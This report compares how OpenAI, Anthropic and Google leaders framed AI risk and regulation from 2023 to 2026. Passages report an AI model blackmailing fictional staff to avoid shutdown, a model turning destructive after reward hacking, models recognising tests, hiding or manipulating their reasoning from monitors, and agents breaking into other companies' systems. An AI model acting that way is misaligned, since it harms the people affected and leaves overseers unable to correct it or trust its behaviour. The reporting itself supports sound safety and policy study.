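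Several points can be made in Altman's defence. He was already enthusiastic in 2023, when he told the Senate that AI's benefits far outweighed its risks, and his testimony that year also committed OpenAI to helping the United States keep its leadership in AI. In 2025 he accepted that some regulation was necessary. Cruz's question was also loaded. A person could support licences for a handful of extremely capable models and still think that a heavy-handed approval process for AI in general would be a disaster.

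Altman did not say that, despite having several chances. Klobuchar's question about a risk-based approach invited him to explain which models deserved stricter treatment, and he answered it in two short sentences. The omission is harder to explain because by 2025 he was telling senators that AGI would arrive within four years. In 2023 he had tied licensing to a threshold of capability, so by his earlier reasoning the case for licensing had become stronger, yet he dropped it.

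Altman also came close to admitting that he had changed his mind. He told Schatz that as he learned "more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy could go too far, with "really bad consequences". This is a respectable but vague reason for changing his position. The change also suited OpenAI, which was raising money for Stargate with the president's support, and the testimony cannot show which consideration mattered more. Altman did reverse his position on government approval of models, but he did not go from fearing AI to celebrating it, because his testimony to Congress had included a good deal of praise for AI from the start.

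### Warnings outside Congress

In June 2025, Altman predicted in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable." Five months later, OpenAI warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks in *AI progress and recommendations*. The two statements are not strictly contradictory, since Altman was describing how he expected events to feel and the company was describing how badly they could go.

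Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Altman again proposed an international body similar to the IAEA at the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said that AI required safeguards immediately and that by 2028 most of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers. His interest in international oversight has been steadier than his interest in American licensing. One reason may be that an international body was a distant prospect, whereas Congress could have passed a licensing law that applied to OpenAI's next model.

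### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI made its most detailed proposal on 2 June 2026, the day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. OpenAI announced the proposal in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) and set it out in full in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's main concern in the proposal is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human work. OpenAI saw early signs of this in its current models. It thought recursive self-improvement might become the most consequential issue in AI safety over the next decade, and noted that governments had no reliable way to measure it.

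The plan rests on what OpenAI calls reverse federalism. California, New York and Illinois had written similar laws on frontier safety, and Congress would turn their common elements into a national law. Developers would have to do the following:

- evaluate their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement;
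- publish a safety framework and reports on how they apply it;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- report serious incidents, protect unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers.

Once this law was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks (federal preemption). Companies that failed in their duties would face "enforceable consequences", and the law would not give them blanket protection from liability for severe harm.

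A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would also evaluate the most capable models before their release. Altman had also wanted tests in 2023, but had not said who should carry them out. OpenAI was now proposing to make government evaluation compulsory, about a year after Altman had said in 2025 that even official standards were unnecessary.

The evaluation stops short of a licence. OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role is to recommend safeguards and "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would then have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity to carry out the evaluations.

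Suppose CAISI found that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards were easy to get around. Under a licensing system, the agency would refuse permission until the developer fixed the problem. Under the blueprint, the developer could release the model the next day. It would have to disclose CAISI's findings, and it could face lawsuits or penalties later if the safeguards proved inadequate. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that no recognised body had evaluated, but this model would have been evaluated. Embarrassment and the threat of liability would stop many companies, but would be least effective against a company that thought it was about to lose the race.

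A line-by-line commentary on the plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raises a related problem. Because developers may release a model when the deadline passes, the test binds them only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with them. Much of the rest of the plan depends on things that do not exist yet, including agreed ways to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and certified firms to carry out assessments. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, as the commentary is titled, warns that Congress could pass the easy part, preemption, long before the new system works, leaving the country with neither state nor federal rules. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but a framework can be enacted years before an agency has the staff to run it.

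According to the same commentary, Anthropic published a competing plan eight days later that would let the government block or reverse a release. At least one American developer was therefore willing to propose a veto in June 2026, and OpenAI chose to leave it out of its own plan.

OpenAI's reasons deserve some weight. A new agency with a veto and too few experts could delay useful models for months, including those that help defenders repair software before attackers exploit it. OpenAI argued that CAISI should take on duties one at a time, as it gets the money and staff for them, and be able to add more as risks become clearer. That reasoning would allow for a veto later, though OpenAI did not propose one. OpenAI also wrote in the blueprint that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". That fits poorly with letting the developer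 decide when to release each model, since release timing is a large part of the pace.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late July federal officials had in practice forced OpenAI to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model and to offer it in restricted tiers. With few published rules, the government was already informally exercising a power that the blueprint would have denied to its official evaluator. A federal law based on the blueprint would have demanded more of OpenAI than the voluntary arrangements of 2025, but it would have been gentler and more predictable than the treatment the company was receiving.

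### From a federal law to a slower pace

Six days after the blueprint, OpenAI returned to its 2023 proposal for an international organisation. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that they had "long believed" in such a body to coordinate leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. They said one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety and society's defences could keep up. The claim of long-held belief is mostly fair, since Altman had proposed an international body in 2023, in 2024 and again in New Delhi, although he left it out of his 2025 testimony.

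According to the same post, OpenAI's first goal is to build an automated AI researcher, and AI may be doing a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki expected research done by AI to determine the speed of AI progress within a few years. It is odd to ask for a way to slow AI development while planning to accelerate it. They argued that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, is too hard for human researchers to solve quickly without AI assistance. This may be true, but it means the company's proposed route to safety depends on the development it considers most dangerous.

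Altman's next version of the international body was milder. In the *Financial Times* on 1 July he proposed a "US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent experts and others. It would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum's power would come mainly from rewarding members with access, whereas the authority proposed in 2023 relied on inspection and the ability to restrict a model. American leadership was also new, and it brought the competitive message of 2025 into a safety proposal.

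That combination is even clearer in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), a 15 July post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. He asked the states to keep to a short common list: published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned them against "policy creep" and told them to leave technical reviews and national security to federal experts. He argued that a patchwork of laws would slow the building of a democratic AI industry that could give "the good guys" better tools. His main complaint about federal testing was that it was inconsistent, and he wanted a repeatable process that would get models to government and other trusted users quickly.

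Two weeks later, on 29 July, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". Pacing, as the term was used in 2026, means deliberately developing frontier models more slowly than is possible, without stopping. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for regulation "that does not slow us down". His July comments followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the comments and adds that, by Altman's account, OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition. Pachocki signed the petition. In the same weeks, Altman said on a podcast that society might need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

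### The September essays

The strongest warning on OpenAI's website in these years is an essay by its chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) argued that the moment "calls for extreme caution". He wrote that progress comes mainly from more computing power, that internal results led him to strongly expect it could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that nobody fully understands the resulting systems.

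Pachocki was not confident in existing safety methods. Developers can reward a model for good behaviour during training, but this is unreliable in situations that the training did not cover. They can also train it on text that encourages good values, but enough later training on very hard tasks may teach it to bend those values to reach a goal. Since neither method is reliable, developers need ways to check how a model will behave. OpenAI's main check is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and its evaluations showed that this was becoming less dependable. Models were getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and more capable when they wrote none down. Much of their reasoning also now blends into conversations with people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise those conversations in training, which may teach a model to hide things.

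He thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he refused to let this "become an excuse for recklessness". He concluded that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until there were shared limits, and he promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary.

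Pachocki went further than the blueprint on the role of the state. He wanted to turn companies' safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Such a bar would be close to the 2023 licence. It would apply while a company is still developing a model, whereas the blueprint's evaluation, even with a veto, could only block a release. Pachocki's proposal is only two sentences long, however, and he did not set a threshold or choose among the possible enforcers.

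Three days later OpenAI's policy department responded. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned and said OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially" raised the safety bar, even imperfect ones. He did not repeat the earlier warnings about policy creep. OpenAI now backed some state bills that it had earlier declined to endorse, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. He also offered to start on common industry standards without waiting for the government. He wrote that safety should take priority if safety bars could not be met without slowing the growth of capabilities. He maintained OpenAI's earlier position that the rules should apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier and should not burden freely downloadable models well behind it.

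OpenAI's texts differ most on what happens when a developer wants to go ahead and someone outside the company thinks it should not:

| Text | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, May 2023 | Test before release, publish results, obtain a licence or register | The government, if it chose licensing |
| *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | Accept inspections, audits and safety tests | An international authority |
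| Senate hearing, May 2025 | Follow "some policy", with details left open | No outside body named |
| Blueprint, June 2026 | Undergo federal evaluation and yearly audits, report incidents | The developer |
| Pachocki, 6 September 2026 | Meet mandated safety bars to continue development | Auditors, agencies or international bodies |
| Lehane, 9 September 2026 | Follow mandatory national rules and shared standards | The developer; no outside body named |

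Lehane's position is the hardest to classify. He wanted governments to establish safety bars for "when and how development should slow or stop", which sounds like Pachocki's position, but he did not say who would enforce them. For legislation, he referred readers to the June blueprint, under which CAISI could not block a release. In the meantime, OpenAI would slow or stop development when it judged this necessary under its own Preparedness Framework.

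OpenAI had returned to most of its 2023 position and in places had gone further. The yearly audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections it now supported were more specific than anything Altman had proposed to the Senate. It had also become willing to discuss a general slowdown as a matter of policy. It had not, however, resumed its support for licensing. On 12 September, three days after Lehane's post, Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but OpenAI's written plan for Congress still left the final decision on each release to the company.

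## Anthropic: continued warnings, stronger policy demands and rivalry with China

By June 2026, when Anthropic proposed a government veto over model releases, its leaders had been warning of catastrophe for more than three years. Their policy demands had changed more than their description of the danger. They also argued throughout that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and this argument became prominent in their statements to the US government in 2025.

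### The hazard as Anthropic described it in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) explained why the company existed. Anthropic thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within a decade, and it was not confident that this would go well. It said nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and checking them would get harder as they improved, just as a novice chess player rarely sees a grandmaster's mistakes. Rapid progress could also start races in which companies or countries deploy systems they have no good reason to trust.

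Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the safety problem would be, so it planned for three possibilities. In the optimistic case, existing training methods are largely good enough, and the main dangers are misuse and economic or political disruption. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. The company would then gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm". If the problem proved slightly less hopeless, the response might be to halt AI progress while safety research continued.

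Anthropic added that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed. This belief is awkward for a company that trains frontier models, since it might learn which case it faced only after helping to build the dangerous system. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need large models to study because many of the most serious problems may appear only in them. It also wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the one it expected.

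Amodei took these warnings to the Senate on 25 July 2023, eight weeks after the extinction statement he had signed. Altman had hardly mentioned extreme risk to the same subcommittee in May. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) dealt mostly with risk, ranging from present problems such as bias and misinformation to autonomous systems that could one day threaten humanity as a whole. Amodei considered this last threat "at least potentially real" but too distant and abstract to legislate on directly. He asked the senators to concentrate on the risk that in two to three years people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biology.

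His evidence came from a six-month study Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. They tested whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that can't be found on Google and normally require specialised expertise. The models could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards. He described the findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. That is understandable given the subject, but it meant outsiders could not check the study from his testimony.

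### Hope in 2024 and alarm in 2026

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. By powerful AI he meant systems more capable than Nobel prize winners in most fields, running in millions of copies. The essay is very hopeful, but he wrote in its first paragraphs that he would probably continue to talk mainly about risks, which he described as "the only thing standing between us" and a good future. He was much less hopeful about politics than about medicine. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour peace or democracy, and some reason to think that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats.

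The warnings returned at much greater length on 26 January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought a national security adviser should then worry about five things:

- the new population might have hostile aims of its own (loss of control);
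- terrorists or disturbed individuals might use its members to cause mass destruction;
- a dictator or a company might use it to seize power;
- it might put large numbers of people out of work or concentrate wealth;
- the sheer speed of change might destabilise societies in ways that are hard to foresee.

Most of the hazards Amodei described in 2026 were ones Anthropic had named in 2023, but he now had more evidence for some of them. In 2023 the company had based its fear of misbehaving AI largely on argument. By 2026 he could describe a laboratory test in which Claude, told it was about to be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded it was a bad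 person. Some critics consider such tests artificial. Amodei replied that the cheating experiment used real training environments, and that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

The biological forecast of 2023 also held up fairly well by Anthropic's own measurements. By mid-2025 its tests suggested that models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several relevant areas, and it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process. Anthropic made both the forecast and the measurements, so a sceptic could want better proof. Amodei thought the best objection was that few people who want to kill at random may have the patience for a process that takes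 months. He considered this too weak to rely on, because a single exception would be enough.

In the essay, Amodei rejected the view that AI will inevitably, or even probably, turn on people, and wrote that with decisive and careful action "our odds are good". He criticised what he called doomerism, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, and blamed some of its louder proponents in 2023 and 2024 for the political backlash that followed. He still thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023. His earliest date for powerful AI had slipped slightly. In October 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one to two years away.

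Readers disagreed about the essay's purpose. Axios presented it as a warning to the world of imminent danger. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz thought it also read as a positioning statement, in which a billionaire asks society to restrain a race he is helping to lead and presents his own company as the only one voicing concern. The criticism is fair about the company's interests. But Amodei also listed AI companies among the actors who might abuse powerful AI and wrote that their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny, which does not obviously promote Anthropic.

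### From mandatory tests to transparency and back

Amodei says Anthropic's policy demands grew stronger as the evidence did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote in June 2026 that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day escape control or help people make biological weapons. But it didn't know exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so he argued that a law written too early could create pointless paperwork and miss the worst dangers. He said Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework showed that a fixed list of requirements could easily put 95 percent of the compliance effort into things that hardly mattered. For similar reasons, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

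Anthropic settled on transparency rules that would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Governments could use what they learned to write better-targeted laws later. In 2025 the company supported laws of this kind in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act), and in early 2026 another in Illinois. It also asked for a federal standard.

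This account leaves out Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023. He told the senators that new models should have to pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release. He added that Congress could go beyond the White House commitments by making the tests mandatory and requiring models to pass them before deployment. He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and said that "this may be a necessary outcome". He also compared AI models with cars and airplanes, as he did again in 2026. He had therefore asked for something close to licensing before he urged caution about early legislation. But he also warned the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy and asked them to fund it, which fits his later worry about badly aimed rules.

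| Text | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, July 2023 | Pass mandatory safety tests before release | The government, through the required standards |
| AI Action Plan submission, March 2025 | Test their models if evidence of critical national security risks appears | Not specified |
| California and New York laws, 2025 | Disclose safety practices | The developer |
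| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Disclose safety practices now; accept stronger rules if evidence justifies them | Not specified |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Undergo third-party tests, secure their models, report incidents | The government |

The fastest change came between January and June 2026. In January, Amodei still thought it most constructive to ask for limited rules while looking for evidence that would justify stronger ones, though he thought the time for a law aimed at biological weapons might come soon. In June he wrote that "now the risks are clearly here", citing mainly the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. He called transparency laws and export controls insufficient, though they had previously "felt like all that was possible".

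The June proposal would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified third party would have to assess each one for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three.

The assessor could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the assessment showed an unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter" the model's deployment. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and to protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

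Amodei modelled the plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Airplanes are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated, so they must pass technical tests, and a regulator can ground them. He argued that frontier AI had reached the same stage. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, which could call for more aggressive measures.

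The comparison is weakest on the tests themselves. Engineers know a great deal about how wings fail, whereas Amodei had said in 2023 that the science of testing AI was far less developed. Models, unlike wings, may also behave differently when they are being tested. Amodei wrote in his January essay that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise during some assessments that it was being tested, and that when researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it treated a test as real life, it behaved worse. A government veto based on such tests could therefore miss a model that behaves well only when tested. The problem is probably smaller for biological and cyber risks, where assessors mainly need to find out what a model can do.

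The veto makes the plan very different from OpenAI's blueprint, which left each release decision to the developer. But "deter" could mean something weaker than a ban, such as heavy penalties, so the veto's strength would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

### Chips, China and American dominance

Anthropic had argued for staying ahead of China from the beginning. The first recommendation in Amodei's 2023 testimony was to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making machines to model weights, so that America could maintain its lead and keep the technology from "bad actors". He said this fitted with safety because control of the supply chain would give the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without falling behind. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military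 superiority, restrict its adversaries' access to chips, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined.

The language became more forceful after President Trump returned to office. On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) answered the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. The response opened with strong support for the effort to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership in artificial intelligence". Anthropic asked the administration to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that existing export controls did not cover, although developers could use it to train and run powerful models. It proposed that countries at high risk of smuggling sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and AI assistance for every federal employee who processes text, images,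 audio or video.

In the same submission, Anthropic asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and to develop national security tests for powerful models, foreign or domestic. It supported both requests with the example of DeepSeek's R1, a free Chinese model that had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, although Anthropic did not think R1 itself was capable enough to be dangerous. In written answers to a House committee after a hearing that June, Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, added that American models such as Claude consistently refused to answer the same questions. Rivalry with China thus became a reason for safety testing, one that an administration sceptical of AI safety might accept more easily.

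In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, that the AI Safety Institute was probably misnamed because its work was really about measuring national security risks (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He adapted the label to his audience but still asked the government to do the testing, and he did not mind what it called the work or where the testing took place.

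His main subject that evening was chips. DeepSeek had just shown that a Chinese company could match American engineering with a modest number of chips, and some observers concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei argued the opposite, in steps:

1. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls by about a factor of four each year as methods improve.
2. At any moment, however, a developer with more chips can still train a better model than one with fewer.
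3. Cheaper methods therefore make large stocks of chips more valuable, because a billion dollars buys a more capable model than it did the year before.
4. Smugglers can move the small numbers of chips that DeepSeek used, but would struggle to move the millions that later models will need.
5. China's own chips are about four years behind, and the gap may take ten to twenty years to close. Whoever leads in AI during that period will have "military and economic dominance everywhere".

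The first three steps are sound if more computing power continues to produce better models. The last step is more speculative, and Amodei conceded that export controls might stimulate China's chip industry. He had a commercial interest in the controls, since they would hold back Chinese competitors. However, Anthropic later said it was giving up significant revenue by restricting sales of its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

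Amodei's case for competing with China is in tension with what Anthropic wrote in March 2023, when it listed races between nations among the possible causes of catastrophe. At the Council, Amodei said it was hard to imagine the United States and China slowing down significantly while AI had so much economic and military value. He thought a narrow agreement might be possible on loss of control, which he said could threaten all of humanity, especially if strong evidence of the danger appeared. His case depends on the leading country using its lead to make AI safer, but a country that believes coming second means military defeat will find that difficult.

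Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the finished plan but asked for stricter export controls and transparency standards. In September 2025, Amodei said that chips might be the "only advantage we have" over China (Axios, *Chips may be "only advantage we have" over China, Amodei says*, 2025). In December, Anthropic's head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). In January 2026, Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

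### The exchange with David Sacks

In his October 2025 essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on 14 October by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

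Amodei (2025) replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He began by strongly agreeing with Vice President Vance's recent remark that people should maximise the good that AI does and minimise the bad. Eight months earlier, at the Paris summit that Amodei called a "missed opportunity", Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Amodei then listed Anthropic's work for the government, its praise for the AI Action Plan and its support for more energy production. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* noted that he never explained why he needed to say all this. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, a prominent technology investor, also defended the company.

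Amodei made no concessions on policy. He defended Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1, and its support for California's SB 53. He repeated his preference for a single federal standard and criticised chip sales to China, which he argued were the real threat to American leadership. He answered the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden startups by pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

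The statement mentions risks in general but does not name biological weapons, loss of control or any other extreme risk. Amodei responded to the accusation of fear-mongering largely by leaving these risks out. Anthropic had already opened its March submission with American dominance, but that document went on to discuss biological weapons. In early December, Amodei was again meeting administration officials and senators, and the agenda included a shared interest in "America and its democratic allies winning the AI race", according to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*.

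The softer tone did not last. Three months after the October statement, *The Adolescence of Technology* criticised American policymakers who denied that AI posed any risks. The statement is best understood as a message for one audience at a difficult moment, because Amodei's policy positions did not change and his warnings soon returned.

### Limits on military use

The October statement also described Anthropic's business with the government, which later became a source of conflict. In July 2025 the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes of AI for national security. Claude was also running on classified government networks through partners such as the software company Palantir. Amodei cited both as evidence that Anthropic and the administration worked well together.

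In 2026 Anthropic and the department publicly disputed how the military could use Claude. Anthropic would not accept its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's essays that year explain the dangers he saw in each. In January he wrote that, as a general rule, democracies should use AI for defence in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considered domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate.

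He did not think existing law gave enough protection. In his example, the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. In the past it would have gained little from this, because nobody could listen to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and combine them into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. A government could therefore do great harm without breaking any law, so a promise to use AI only lawfully would not be enough.

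Amodei's position on autonomous weapons was less absolute, because he thought they had legitimate uses in defending countries such as Ukraine. He mainly feared that a drone army could let a handful of people use force without anyone else's cooperation, whereas human soldiers may refuse an unlawful order. In June 2026, he proposed laws that would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, let courts or a legal review panel switch such weapons off, and stop the government from buying citizens' data from private brokers for bulk analysis.

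These proposals are in tension with the aviation-style regulator in the same essay. Amodei feared that AI would give governments too much power, but he also wanted to give the government power over which models companies could release. He argued that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, so each needed checks. The plan therefore depends on its safeguards against political favouritism, because the official deciding whether to block a model could belong to an administration that had recently quarrelled with the model's developer.

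## Google and Google DeepMind: different messages from one company

Amodei's essays and Anthropic's official papers usually named the same dangers, though they did not always put them first. Google's message depended more on who was speaking. The leaders of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, discussed extreme risk in interviews from 2023, while Google's chief executive and policy staff talked mainly about opportunity. The laboratory's technical documents fell between the two. Their list of dangers grew in 2025, the same year Google told the US government that policymakers had paid too much attention to risk.

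### Hassabis and Legg in interviews

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the *Guardian* that the world must take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change" and must respond faster than it had to the climate crisis (DailyAI, *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis*, 2023). He listed help with making bioweapons among the dangers (Milmo, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, 2023). Hassabis suggested that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews scientific evidence for governments but cannot inspect or forbid anything. In May, OpenAI's founders had proposed a much stronger body, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog.

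Hassabis said in 2023 that AI risk must be treated as seriously as the climate crisis. He said that current AI posed no such risk, but that the next few generations might once they could plan and remember, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023). He also said he was not in the "pessimistic" camp, as Milmo noted a few days later in *Hope or horror?* (2023). The Future of Life Institute dates the climate comparison to 2024, after the Bletchley summit, but he made it before the summit.

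His warnings in 2025, when he still ran Google DeepMind, were more specific. The institute records that he told *Time* that AI was a dual-use technology like nuclear energy and could be "terribly destructive". In another interview he said that AGI was only a "handful of years away". He also said he was very worried about deception by AI models, which he called "incredibly dangerous" and wanted government security institutes to investigate.

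Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, told Axios in April 2025 that AI was a very powerful technology that "can and should be regulated". Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that a slightly slower pace might be good, and in September he supported Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. Nothing either man said later suggests he regretted signing the extinction statement.

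### Pichai and Google's official statements

Sundar Pichai's best-known speeches from the same years focus on AI's opportunities. He spoke to the United Nations of a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" in September 2024, and in Paris five months later he warned of the risk of missing out. The Future of Life Institute supports its finding about Google's leadership with only one quotation from Pichai, the Paris remark. That is thin evidence for a broad claim about someone who speaks in public so often, but the two speeches do show what he chose to emphasize to large audiences of governments.

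Similarly, Google writes on its policy website that people have come to associate AI responsibility with avoiding risks, but that the company also counts improving lives and tackling social and scientific problems as part of it. This position is reasonable, since withholding a useful medicine from patients also does harm, but it also allows Google to describe almost any successful product as responsible.

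The two men were never completely divided. In 2023 both signed Manyika, Dean and colleagues' *Why we focus on AI*, a statement of Google's aims, which said that the company was developing AI "boldly and responsibly" and that its innovations could improve lives everywhere. Hassabis put his name to Google's optimistic message again in February 2025, on a more contentious subject.

### The end of the weapons pledge

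Google's limits on military work dated from a staff revolt. The company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the American military as part of a programme called Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel it, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google responded in June with a set of principles. In Google's *AI Principles*, the company listed four kinds of technology for which it would not design or deploy AI:

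- those likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- those whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law.

Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list was still online on 30 January 2025. Google removed it on 4 February and announced new principles the same day in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Manyika and Hassabis (2025). Hassabis signed as chief executive and co-founder of Google DeepMind. Manyika and Hassabis did not mention the list or say that Google had dropped anything.

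Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for the revision. Since 2018, AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. The G7 group of rich democracies, the International Organization for Standardization and several governments had also published frameworks, so companies could rely on common standards. They also cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" amid increasingly complex geopolitics. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. Companies and governments that share those values, they argued, should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

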